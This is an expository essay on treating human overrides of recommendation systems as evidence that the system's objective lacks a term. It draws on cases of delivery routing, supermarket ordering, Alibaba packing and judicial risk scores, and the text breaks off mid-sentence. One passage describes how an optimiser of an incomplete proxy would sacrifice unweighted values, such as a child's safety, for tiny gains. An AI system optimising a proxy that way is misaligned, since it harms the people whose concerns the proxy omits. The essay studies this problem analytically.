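# Human overrides of AI recommendations as evidence of a missing objective

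## What an override can mean

A recommendation system is software that proposes an action and leaves the decision to a person. Supermarkets use such systems to order stock, and hospitals use them to warn doctors about prescriptions. An override is a person's decision to reject, replace or alter what the system recommends or is doing. A veto is an override that only rejects. As a safeguard, the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring software. The checklist includes questions about how an employer logs overrides and whether there is a mechanism for using them in later updates of the system.

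Overrides are common. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Singh and colleagues propose using each override as data about what the system should have recommended, whereas such figures are usually taken to mean that the alerts are poor or that doctors are tired of them. Using overrides this way requires first working out what they are evidence of. An override may expose a gap in the system's objective, but overrides also have several other causes, and a repair that suits one cause can do damage when the cause was another.

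### Objectives and missing terms

An objective is what a system maximises or minimises, whether a formula, a learned score or a written instruction. Many objectives work on features, which are measured properties of an outcome, such as the length of a journey or the fuel it uses. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In a route planner for delivery vans, x₁ could be the minutes a route takes, and x₂ could be 1 if the route passes a school and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = −1, each minute subtracts one point. The formula is then a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible.

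Suppose the planner's designer counted only minutes, so that w₂ is zero. One route takes 50 minutes and passes the school, and another takes 54 minutes and avoids it. The planner scores them −50 and −54 and recommends the first, but the dispatcher overrides it and chooses the second. If the dispatcher is using the same formula with a different w₂, then −54 must be greater than −50 + w₂, so w₂ is below −4 and avoiding the school is worth more than 4 minutes to the dispatcher.

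One veto cannot show how much more than 4 minutes avoiding the school is worth to the dispatcher. If on another day the way around takes 60 minutes, 10 more than the route past the school, and the dispatcher lets the van pass the school, the value lies between 4 and 10 minutes. This value is meaningful only as an exchange rate between time and avoiding the school, since doubling the weights on both would leave every choice unchanged. A dispatcher who would never send a van past a school, however long the detour, is following a rule rather than applying a weight, and a veto that adds only 4 minutes can't distinguish the two.

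A missing term is something the people responsible care about but the objective gives no weight to. This can happen in two ways, and one takes more work to fix. If the planner's map already marks schools, someone only has to enter a number for w₂. If the map doesn't record schools, no adjustment of the existing weights will reliably reproduce the dispatcher's choices until someone adds that feature.

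Minutes are a proxy in this example, a measurable quantity that the planner optimises in place of what the company wants from a delivery. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world, with limited resources and a reward function that covers only some of those attributes. It derives conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Giving up something the reward function omits doesn't lower the reward, so the optimiser will do so for even the smallest gain in something the function includes. For example, the planner would send a van past the school gate to save ten seconds. The paper also shows that the person can do better by updating the proxy over time. A dispatcher's vetoes could prompt such an update if a missing term is the reason for them.

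Terms also go missing when software writes the formula. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the mistakes that language models make when they turn a description of a planning problem into an optimisation model, including the omission of a key objective term. For example, a staffing plan should count wages, hiring costs and firing costs. If the formula omits firing costs, it treats layoffs as free, and the "optimal" plan may repeatedly fire and rehire people. Experts checked 6,292 optimisation models written by thirteen language models and found errors of any kind in the objective in only 92, compared with 1,126 that had errors in the decision variables. That rate is low, but a checker can catch this kind of omission by comparing the formula with the problem description, which calls for the missing term, whereas nobody had written down the school anywhere.

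### Four readings of one veto

A missing term is only one possible explanation for the dispatcher's override. The planner may have predicted the driving time wrongly. It forecast 50 minutes, but at half past eight the street fills with parents' cars and the drive takes 65. The formula is designed to pick the quickest route, which is also what the dispatcher wants, so the forecast needs fixing.

The dispatcher may instead have private information, meaning a relevant fact that the system lacks. For example, a driver may have just phoned to report that a burst water main has closed the road. The objective is correct in this case too. Adding a penalty for passing schools would not give the planner information about burst mains, and it would lengthen journeys on every day when the road is open.

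The dispatcher may also have made a mistake, such as reading "50" as "59", clicking on the wrong line, or misjudging how slow the road is. Learning from this veto would then build the mistake into the planner. These explanations must all be ruled out before the veto shows that the dispatcher values avoiding the school. Even then, the company may have no reason to adopt that value, for instance if the dispatcher simply dislikes the street.

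Researchers have modelled several of these possibilities, usually two at a time. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models a manager who makes a hiring decision after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. The manager may have private information that the algorithm lacks, and may not share the designer's objective, so either could lead the manager to depart from the recommendation. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) separate error from difference in aim. They call a person "noisy" if they cannot always recognise what they prefer, and "misaligned" with an algorithm if their true preferences differ from the algorithm's. In their example, which is also about routes, Alice likes the first of three routes best, but one time in ten she wrongly ranks the second above it. If a map service shows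 her only the first and the third, she picks her favourite every time. Someone who saw her choose the second route by mistake might wrongly conclude that she prefers it.

Singh and colleagues go furthest in matching each cause of an override to a remedy. They sort clinicians' overrides into five types. If the clinician knows something the chart doesn't show, such as that a patient has mentioned skipping doses, the remedy is to expand the record of the patient's state. If the clinician has the same information as the system and still disagrees, the override should change the reward model, a reward function learned from human judgments. If the clinician lacked time, they would change nothing and drop the case from the data. If a clinic rule supersedes the recommendation, the rule should be added to the description of the setting. If the clinician lacks skill or confidence, that belongs in a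 separate model of who can carry out what.

The scheme was developed from work in a live deployment, but its predictions have not yet been validated. Its category of clinical judgment also covers two of the readings above. The example is an experienced internist who rejects a heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6. The doctor may be predicting harm more accurately than the system, or may agree with the system's prediction but give the harm more weight, and the objective is at fault only in the second case.

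### What a run of vetoes adds

Repeated vetoes help distinguish between some of these explanations. Suppose that, before any veto, there is a 0.2 probability that the objective lacks a term for the school and a 0.8 probability that the dispatcher merely slips now and then. The dispatcher vetoes a school route with probability 0.8 if the term is missing and 0.1 if slips are the only cause. The joint probability of a missing term and a veto is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and that of slips and a veto is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After one veto, the probability of a missing term is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67.

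A veto is eight times as likely under one explanation as under the other, so each veto multiplies the odds of the first explanation by eight. The odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 2 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 128 to 1 after three vetoes in a row, which is a probability of 0.99.

The calculation must also include acceptances. A dispatcher who is considering the school accepts the route one time in five, while one who rejects routes only by mistake accepts it nine times in ten. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that the dispatcher is considering the school by two-ninths. After one veto and one acceptance, the probability is 0.31, but it would still be 0.67 if the log stored only the veto. Vetoes count separately only if they are independent evidence, so three in one morning because of the same burst main count as one.

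The larger weakness is that the earlier figure of 0.99 depended on considering only two explanations, a slip and a missing term. Suppose the dispatcher once drove the school road during roadworks and has believed ever since that it takes an hour. This dispatcher cares only about minutes, but will veto the route as regularly as one who cares about the children. If this false belief has a prior probability of 0.1, taken from the share for slips, and the same 0.8 chance of producing a veto, then after three vetoes the missing term has a probability of 0.66 and the false belief 0.33, with slips near zero. After three hundred vetoes, the ratio between the missing term and the false belief is still 2 to 1.

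Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this possibility into a program that infers preferences from behaviour. In one example, a walker takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and the program allows for both explanations. In another example, the walker ends up at the doughnut shop on two days out of three. A model that treats every departure from the best choice as random noise infers that the walker likes doughnuts. Their model, which allows for giving in to temptation, assigns a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

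Overrides by many people can also mislead if those people share the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues imagine 35 of 50 doctors declining to start a recommended heart drug because they have little practice with it. A system that counted those overrides as preferences would stop recommending a correct treatment.

### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the general difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. Together, R and p produce a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees the policy and wants to recover R.

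Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. The dispatcher's behaviour is thus compatible with wanting to protect children, with caring only about minutes, and with wanting to put children in danger. More observation does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. An assistant also cannot guarantee a small shortfall by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible.

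The natural reply is that most of these planners are absurd and we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair of planner and reward function that explains the behaviour also generates it, because running the planner on the reward function yields the policy. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
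2. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines make a complete pair. One such pair is a person who wants nothing and acts out the policy regardless. Another is a person whose only wish is to perform each action in the policy, and who does so perfectly.
3. These hollow explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity will not rule them out.
4. Now take the explanation that people would find reasonable, reverse the sign of its reward function, and use a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel, the behaviour is identical, and the program has grown by very little.

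The last step implies that two explanations of the dispatcher's behavior are about equally simple: that the dispatcher wants to keep vans away from children and does so competently, or that the dispatcher wants to harm children and always fails.

These steps hold for any programming language in which the operations involved are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the reasonable explanation is considerably longer than the hollow ones. They point out that it would have to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe. Neither point is conclusive, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, much as the laws of physics may be complicated and still be the shortest account of what physicists observe. If something like wants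 and biases really does produce human action, the shortest program might contain them. Even then, the reversed explanation would differ by only a few symbols and make the same predictions, so no observation could favour one over the other.

### What does separate wants from errors

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Judging by the cards, she will probably win, but Bob's confidence suggests she will lose. She may want the money and trust the cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call.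 In practice, one could tell which she had by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards.

The same test works on the dispatcher. If the vetoes stop once measured travel times appear on the screen, the dispatcher was wrong about the travel times. If the dispatcher reads 50 and 54 and still sends the van around, it is much more likely that the objective is missing a term. The test rests on the normative assumption that nobody cares about schoolchildren only when the travel times are hidden. That assumption is safe, but the dispatcher's behaviour does not establish it. Some other explanations can be checked without a theory of the dispatcher's mind, using road records to see whether the street was closed and the van's log to see how long the drive took.

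Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about detecting bias by watching a person's choices or by testing them. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail and learns from the outcomes, but may perceive those outcomes in a distorted way. Suppose a dispatcher notices only two of every three on-time arrivals. A road that is on time 90% of the time then looks like one that is on time 60% of the time, and the dispatcher behaves exactly like a colleague who perceives arrivals accurately in a town where every road is a third less reliable. For a fixed distortion like this one, no analysis of the choices alone can distinguish the two cases better than guessing. An observer can detect confirmation bias, in which the distortion grows with the person's confidence, by making a favoured option fail several times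 in a row, because an unbiased user gives up on the option while a biased user keeps choosing it. This test can fail for fixed distortions, and using it on the dispatcher would mean deliberately delaying vans.

A gentler method is to study people where their aims are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this by learning how people's behaviour relates to their rewards from cases in which the rewards are given. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach in economics. When a player is serving, we can assume that winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0, and with the reward fixed, the player's choices become evidence about their beliefs. The company could offer its dispatcher pairs of routes with no school on either and count how often the dispatcher chooses the slower one. That would replace the assumed slip rate of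 0.1 with a measured one.

Even when a term is plainly missing, any estimate of its size depends on an assumption about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if one assumes only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero with experience, their behaviour reveals in general no more than their favourite action in each situation. Estimating how much they prefer it requires a stronger assumption. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its value, so people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose the dispatcher takes the 54-minute route on 80% of mornings. If one extra minute of value multiplies the odds of choosing a route by e, about 2.7, avoiding the school is worth 5.4 minutes. If the dispatcher's choices are noisier, and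 it takes two minutes of value to multiply the odds by e, the same vetoes imply 6.8 minutes.

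## Store managers who changed automatic orders

Supermarket ordering software forecasts sales, checks the stock and proposes how much of each product to order, and a store manager can confirm or change the proposal. Such systems typically weigh the cost of holding stock against the risk of an empty shelf. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) studied how managers in one chain changed these orders and used the changes to correct the system.

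One study used records of orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item–store combinations in five stores, counting a product once for each store that sold it. The automatic ordering system's objective was to minimise cost. Managers consistently took orders that it had advised for peak days and moved them to earlier, non-peak days.

Goods that arrive early sit in the shop for longer, so a system that counts only the cost of holding stock will record every one of these changes as a loss. The manager might still be right. Suppose a shop expects 60 crates on Thursday and 140 on Friday. Its staff can shelve 100 crates a day at a cost of 1 euro each, and each extra crate costs 2 euros because someone has to stay late. Shelving then costs 60 euros on Thursday and 180 on Friday, or 240 in all. If the manager moves 40 crates from Friday to Thursday, shelving costs 100 euros each day, or 200 in all.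 Keeping those 40 crates for an extra day costs perhaps 10 cents each, or 4 euros. The change saves the chain 36 euros, but the system records a loss of 4 euros because it doesn't count shelving costs.

This saving exists only because the cost of shelving rises faster than the number of crates. At a flat rate of 1 euro per crate, the shop would pay 200 euros however the deliveries were spread across the days, so moving them would save nothing. Adding a weight on the total number of crates to the objective would therefore change nothing. The objective needs a new feature that records how much work falls on each day. This is the harder kind of repair, as with the delivery planner whose map does not show schools.

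### Which products the managers moved

Van Donselaar and colleagues could not read a preference for even workloads directly from the order records. They used regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to past cases. A simple version would be:

days brought forward = β₀ + β₁ × (pack size) + β₂ × (shelf space) + …

Each coefficient β estimates how much the managers' behaviour changes with one characteristic of the product when the others stay the same. Van Donselaar and colleagues found that five characteristics helped to explain which orders the managers brought forward:

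- **Case pack size relative to average demand.** A case pack is the box in which the warehouse ships a product. A box of 24 jars of a rare spice may last for months, and a box of 24 cartons of milk may be gone by noon.
- **Net shelf space.** Goods that arrive early need somewhere to go. If they don't fit on the shelf, staff must take them to a back room and handle them again later.
- **Product variety.** This is the number of other items in the same group.
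- **Demand uncertainty.** Some products sell much less predictably than others.
- **Seasonality error.** This is the gap between a product's recent daily sales and the weekly pattern that its past sales would predict.

The link between variety and ordering is the least obvious. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a later study that reuses several of these measures, explains that shops usually stock a wide range in a product group when customers won't accept a substitute. Running out of one item in such a group is more likely to lose the sale.

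Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were improving on the system by considering the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales possible with better-stocked shelves, both of which the system left out. Pack size and shelf space relate mostly to handling costs, while variety and uncertain demand relate mostly to the extra sales.

The regression makes some other explanations unlikely. If managers had changed orders by accident, their changes would not line up with the size of the box. Private information about a street fair or a broken freezer would affect a few products for a few days, so it would not easily explain a consistent pattern across thousands of them. But part of the pattern seems to come from seasonality error, where the system misjudges how a product's sales vary over the week. In those cases, a manager who orders early may be correcting a bad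 forecast, and would not need to if the forecast were better. The overrides can therefore contain evidence of both a missing term in the objective and a prediction error, and a single average would mix the two.

People can also raise orders because stock records are wrong, whatever the system's objective. In experiments reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people placed orders after seeing a language model's recommendation. The model could consult a standard ordering formula, but some earlier shipments had never arrived and the formula still counted them as stock in transit, so its orders were too small. The model sometimes failed to detect the error and followed the formula, and people then raised the order. In an order log, these increases would look much like those of managers who give full shelves more weight than the system does, but the right fix is to write off the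 lost shipments.

A regression also cannot establish that the company should want what its managers want. Van Donselaar and colleagues start from the possibility that managers' incentives differ from the system's objective, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) lists differently weighted objectives as one reason people only partly follow algorithms. A manager who only wanted a quiet Saturday would also move heavy work to Thursday. The conflict is probably small here, because the chain pays for the labour that an uneven workload wastes.

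### A rule copied from the managers

To correct the system, van Donselaar and colleagues turned the regression into an ordering rule. The rule adjusts the system's advice in the way the managers' past behaviour would predict. They describe it in their 2007 working paper as a heuristic meant to mimic the managers.

The approach comes from "management coefficients" theory, which Bowman (1963) set out in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*. Bowman worked on how factories plan production and employment. A simple planning rule of that kind could be:

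next month's workforce = a × (this month's workforce) + b × (forecast sales)

The usual way to choose a and b is to estimate the costs of hiring workers, dismissing them and leaving them idle, and then calculate the values that minimize the total. Bowman instead derived such coefficients from management's own past decisions, and illustrated and tested the idea on half a dozen cases. The method is attractive when some of the costs are hard to measure, since a manager may respond to a cost for years without ever estimating it.

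Bowman's theory is that managers make good decisions on average but vary a great deal around that average, so a rule that copies their average decision could do better than they do. If the manager of the shop with 200 crates brings 20 crates forward one week and 60 the next, the average is 40, which is exactly right, but shelving costs 220 euros in each of those weeks. With a rule that brings 40 forward every week, shelving costs 200 euros a week.

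Van Donselaar and colleagues report roughly this. Their rule spread the handling work more evenly than the store managers did, with a similar average number of days of inventory (how long the shop's stock would last at the normal rate of sale). According to *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, which follows the same design, they drew their first data set from three stores and their second, for testing a policy, from two others, so the result was not merely due to fitting the rule to the stores that had produced it.

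This is good evidence that the correction served one of the two missing factors, provided that an even workload saves money, which a chain can check against its wage bill. It is weaker evidence about the other factor, because neither workload nor days of inventory measures whether fuller shelves increased sales.

The rule also differs from a repaired objective because it only predicts what managers would have done and includes no price for an hour of shelving. If the chain hired a night crew who could shelve any number of crates cheaply, managers would no longer have a reason to move orders, but the rule would keep moving them until someone refitted it to new decisions. If the objective included a handling cost, someone would only have to update that cost.

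Ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, took this more direct approach for a large retail chain in the Netherlands. There, the uneven workload was at the distribution centre, where staff pick goods for many stores. Ordinary ordering rules could create more picking on some days than the centre could manage. Ten Hagen built a method that brings store deliveries forward to balance the work. On the chain's data, it cut the capacity shortage by 50% without major problems in the stores, and the cut could reach 70% if stores kept slightly more stock in their back rooms. The method needed no record of overrides, but someone had to know already that the workload mattered, which the managers' changes in the earlier study could reveal.

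Copying an average also discards private information along with the mistakes. *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* tested Bowman's idea at an electronics firm. A rule based on the manager's average past behaviour did considerably better than the manager's initial production plans, which were made with little information about future sales. When the manager later revised the plans using reliable information about the sales of particular items, the manager's decisions were clearly better than the rule. This is a reason for a supermarket to use the corrected rule as the new advice and still let managers change it.

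Bowman's method also assumes that a manager's errors cancel out over time, so it treats the manager's average decision as good judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the errors all push in the same direction, they remain in the average and the method counts them as good judgment too.

### Smaller orders after an empty shelf

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes this kind of error at an upmarket European chain. The study covers 472 packaged meat and chilled ready-meal products in three stores. One employee in each store checked the system's proposals for each product group.

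These employees ordered less than the system advised in 14.6% of cases (1,370 of 9,361) when the product had not run out in the previous week, and in 20.7% (410 of 1,982) when it had. They ordered more than advised in 6.1% of cases without a recent stockout and in 3.5% after one. If they were trying to avoid another stockout, one would expect them to order less than advised less often, and more than advised more often.

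The study attributes the extra cuts to censorship bias, the tendency to treat sales as if they were the whole demand. Sales figures are "censored" when the shop runs out, because they leave out the customers who came too late. Suppose a shop that opens for twelve hours has 12 ready meals and sells the last one after eight hours. It sold 1.5 an hour, so a full day's demand was probably about 18. Forecasting methods designed for this problem extend that rate to the rest of the day, and a system that uses them would plan for 18. An employee with this bias sees sales of 12, thinks the proposed order is too large and cuts it.

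Only part of the six-point difference comes from this bias. After a stockout, a system that has allowed for lost sales will often propose a larger order than usual, and people tend to stay close to numbers they are used to, which is known as anchoring. An employee who normally orders 12 may cut an order for 18 for that reason alone. After controlling for anchoring and other influences, the study estimates that a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.7. Cuts made up 8.6% of all 20,787 decisions, including those for which the system proposed no order. The effect of the bias is therefore noticeable but uncertain in size, and anchoring had a stronger effect.

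A dislike of wasting perishable food, an obvious candidate for something the employees were protecting and the objective lacked, would have given them reason to cut orders every week and no special reason to do so after a product had sold out. Their pay also gave them much the same aim as the chain, since they had a fixed salary and a bonus that depended on the store's annual profit. The software's supplier said that the system favoured neither too much stock nor too little. The effect of a recent stockout remained in further analyses that tested whether the employees were evening out their workload or moving orders forward, as van Donselaar's managers had done.

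The strongest reason to call these cuts mistakes is the stockouts that followed, which the study calls "self-inflicted". The predicted chance of a stockout was 37% when an employee cut an order after a recent stockout, compared with 15% when there had been no recent stockout. To isolate the effect of the cuts, the study estimates one equation for the decision to cut and another for the stockout together, which allows for unrecorded influences on both.

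The cuts account for only part of the difference between 37% and 15%, because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again even if nobody changes the order. On the model's scale, the two situations differ by 0.76. Of that, 0.54 is the general effect of a recent stockout and 0.22 is the additional effect when an employee also cuts the order. The additional effect is statistically significant and supports the claim that cuts after a stockout do particular harm, though less than the two percentages suggest on their own.

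The study then simulated what would have happened if the system had blocked certain cuts. It used data collected a year later from two other stores of the same chain, where employees made 842 cuts, 154 of which led to stockouts. It compared blocking cuts made within seven days of a stockout with blocking small cuts (below the average of eight units) or large ones.

| Cuts the system would block | Number blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Change in profit from sales | Change in cost of holding stock |
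|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Large cuts | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The two percentages in each row have different bases, so the study multiplies the change in profit by 4.14 before comparing them. It uses that figure because the average profit on a unit was 4.14 times the cost of holding it, including expected spoilage. On this measure, blocking cuts made after a stockout would have brought a benefit of about 4.3 at a cost of 1.02. The benefit of blocking large cuts would also have exceeded the cost, by a smaller margin, but blocking small cuts would have lost money.

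The new stores also provide a rough check on the earlier result. Of the 128 cuts made after a recent stockout, 51 (40%) led to another stockout. Of the other 714 cuts, 103 (14%) led to a stockout. These rates are close to the study's estimates of 37% and 15% from the first three stores.

But the policy would also have blocked 77 cuts that did no visible harm. Some of the employees may have known that demand was about to fall, so the study suggests that a warning might be enough. Its figures also come from a simulation. A stockout would be less costly than the calculation assumes if customers who find one ready meal missing buy another, and more costly if they shop elsewhere.

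A rule copied from these employees would have ordered less every time a product had just sold out. Recorded data predicted these cuts, just as they predicted the orders that managers in van Donselaar's study brought forward. But van Donselaar's rule evened out the work while stock stayed about the same, whereas these cuts emptied shelves that the employees themselves had reason to keep full. A chain that wants to learn from its managers therefore needs to record what followed each change as well as the change itself.

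Findings about one kind of product may also not apply to another. The perishables study tested seven product measures adapted from van Donselaar and colleagues, and only the size of the item and the variety in its group helped predict cuts to orders. Pack size and seasonality error, which had mattered in the stores studied earlier, did not.

### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Both supermarket studies raised the question of whether the system should adopt people's changes or prevent them. An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested an option between these two. Packing software there assigns items to boxes and sets the order in which workers pack them, to make good use of each box's volume. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages. They typically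 took a larger box, and the departures slowed packing.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* notes that they treat a switch to a smaller box as a sign of this, since a worker who fits everything into less space has evidently improved on the plan. In a complexity deviation, the worker cannot or will not carry out the instruction exactly. An order with many items or awkward shapes may fit the box in theory but still be very hard to pack.

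This second category combines workers who can't find the arrangement the algorithm calculated with workers who could find it but think the saved cardboard isn't worth the trouble. The distinction matters here because the first group needs clearer instructions, while the second may be responding to effort that the objective leaves out.

The new algorithm did not distinguish between these workers. It used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Sun and colleagues tested it over two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning each order to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence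 of an improvement than either supermarket study provides. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, with the time saved outweighing any extra spending on boxes.

The case for saying that the algorithm learned a missing objective starts from those savings. Alibaba pays for workers' time as well as for cardboard. A fuller objective would be to minimise

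total cost = m × (size of box) + w × (packing time)

and software that considers only how well it fills the box has set w to zero. The workers' switches drew attention to packages on which this was expensive, and the new instructions reduced the cost.

The algorithm, however, learned to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box. It did not estimate w or how long each box would take to pack. Under the old instructions, workers did not move up to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. Giving those packages a larger box uses more material, even where the worker would have managed without it. If cardboard became twice as expensive, an algorithm that weighed material against packing time could go back to smaller boxes for some orders. With an algorithm that predicts switches, someone would have to decide again how likely a switch must be before it recommends a larger box.

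The workers' behaviour is also a poor guide to w. A worker who switched to a larger box may simply have tried the smaller one, failed to fit everything in, and fetched another. Departing from the recommended box made packing slower, so the switch is not evidence that the worker was saving time. The new algorithm can spare the worker that second trip even if nobody has discovered a new preference.

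This evidence suggests that the algorithm mostly accommodated a habit or a difficulty, which reduced a problem that the original objective had ignored. This can be sensible, because a plan that a worker will abandon halfway is often worse than a less ambitious one that the worker will complete. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* uses the term "adherence-aware" for recommendations that allow for the chance that people won't follow them. But adapting to workers in this way could also preserve a habit that training would have removed.

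Alibaba could give workers a diagram, time them as they follow the original instruction exactly, and compare their times with those of colleagues who pack the same orders into a larger box. If the smaller box still takes longer, the objective needs a term for packing time; otherwise, the workers needed the diagram.

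## Judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule risk scores

A supermarket can find out whether a manager was right to change an order by checking the shelf a few days later. A court usually can't check a bail decision this way, because no one finds out whether a jailed defendant would have been safe to release.

At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge often sees a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the system in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each defendant receives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The formula assigns points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and the software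 turns the two scores into a recommendation. In about 84% of cases it recommends release, with or without regular check-ins. The highest score for a new arrest always produces a recommendation to detain.

The judge has information that the formula does not use, including a detailed description of the charges and any concerns a pretrial services officer noted. Judges may also have aims that the formula does not include. A judge may worry more about violence than about missed hearings, or may hesitate to jail a teenager.

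### A judge scored on one outcome

Suppose a judge will release only one of two defendants. Ana has a 30% chance of missing court and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime. Ben's chances are 15% and 5%. A score that predicts only missed court dates rates Ben as the lower risk. A judge who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a missed court date counts 30 + 10 × 1 = 40 against Ana and 15 + 10 × 5 = 65 against Ben, and releases Ana. If a researcher compares the two choices by missed court dates alone, the judge appears to have taken twice the risk for no reason.

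Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this problem omitted-payoff bias. A decision looks like a mistake because the evaluation counts only one of the outcomes the decision-maker cares about. The bias matters for their own comparison of bail judges with an algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, report that the Kleinberg team's simulation suggested letting the algorithm decide could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. If the judges were giving up some safety for another aim, part of that gain would come at the expense of that aim.

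Researchers can test for the bias by scoring the algorithm's decisions on other things judges might care about, such as racial equality. The same simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparities. If judges were accepting more crime for the sake of racial equality, they should have done better than the algorithm on equality, so that aim is a poor explanation for the gap. This test only covers aims that someone has thought of and can measure.

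### Leniency toward young defendants

Stevenson and Doleac found a plausible missing objective in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in sentencing for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The scores were meant to identify low-risk offenders who could receive an alternative to jail or prison. Judges kept the final decision, and fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative received one.

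Young people reoffend more often than older people, so age has a large weight in almost every score that predicts reoffending. These scores have no term for blame, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's effect on young defendants by comparing them with older ones, before and after the tool was introduced, among offenders who were eligible for scoring and those who were not. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. They estimated from a simulation that the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation, so the judges' discretion prevented roughly three-quarters of the extra punishment.

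Private information probably doesn't explain this pattern, since the judge knows the defendant's age and the formula includes it. Judges might instead have underestimated how often young people reoffend, but they had the score in front of them. They may have distrusted the score, and they had some reason to, because even the best predictions that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

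A judge might also believe that prison makes young people more likely to reoffend. That judge would share the tool's aim and disagree only about how to achieve it. Stevenson and Doleac tested the general form of this belief, that incarceration increases reoffending, by comparing offenders just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changed. These offenders were otherwise similar, but those just above were more likely to go to prison or jail. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This suggests that the belief would be wrong for offenders near the cutoff, though judges could still hold it. The long legal tradition of leniency toward the young, which predates the tool, is better evidence that judges had a different aim. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the judges' departures "suggestive of alternative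 objectives".

In the courts where the tool had the most influence, the judges were also more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores. A program that learned from these overrides would find both patterns. Deciding that the objective should include youth but not race requires a legal and moral judgment, which cannot be based on how often judges made each kind of override.

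If Virginia wanted its recommendations to reflect the judges' view of youth, removing age from the score would be a poor way to do it, because the forecast would become less accurate. The tool could keep the forecast and subtract a separate allowance:

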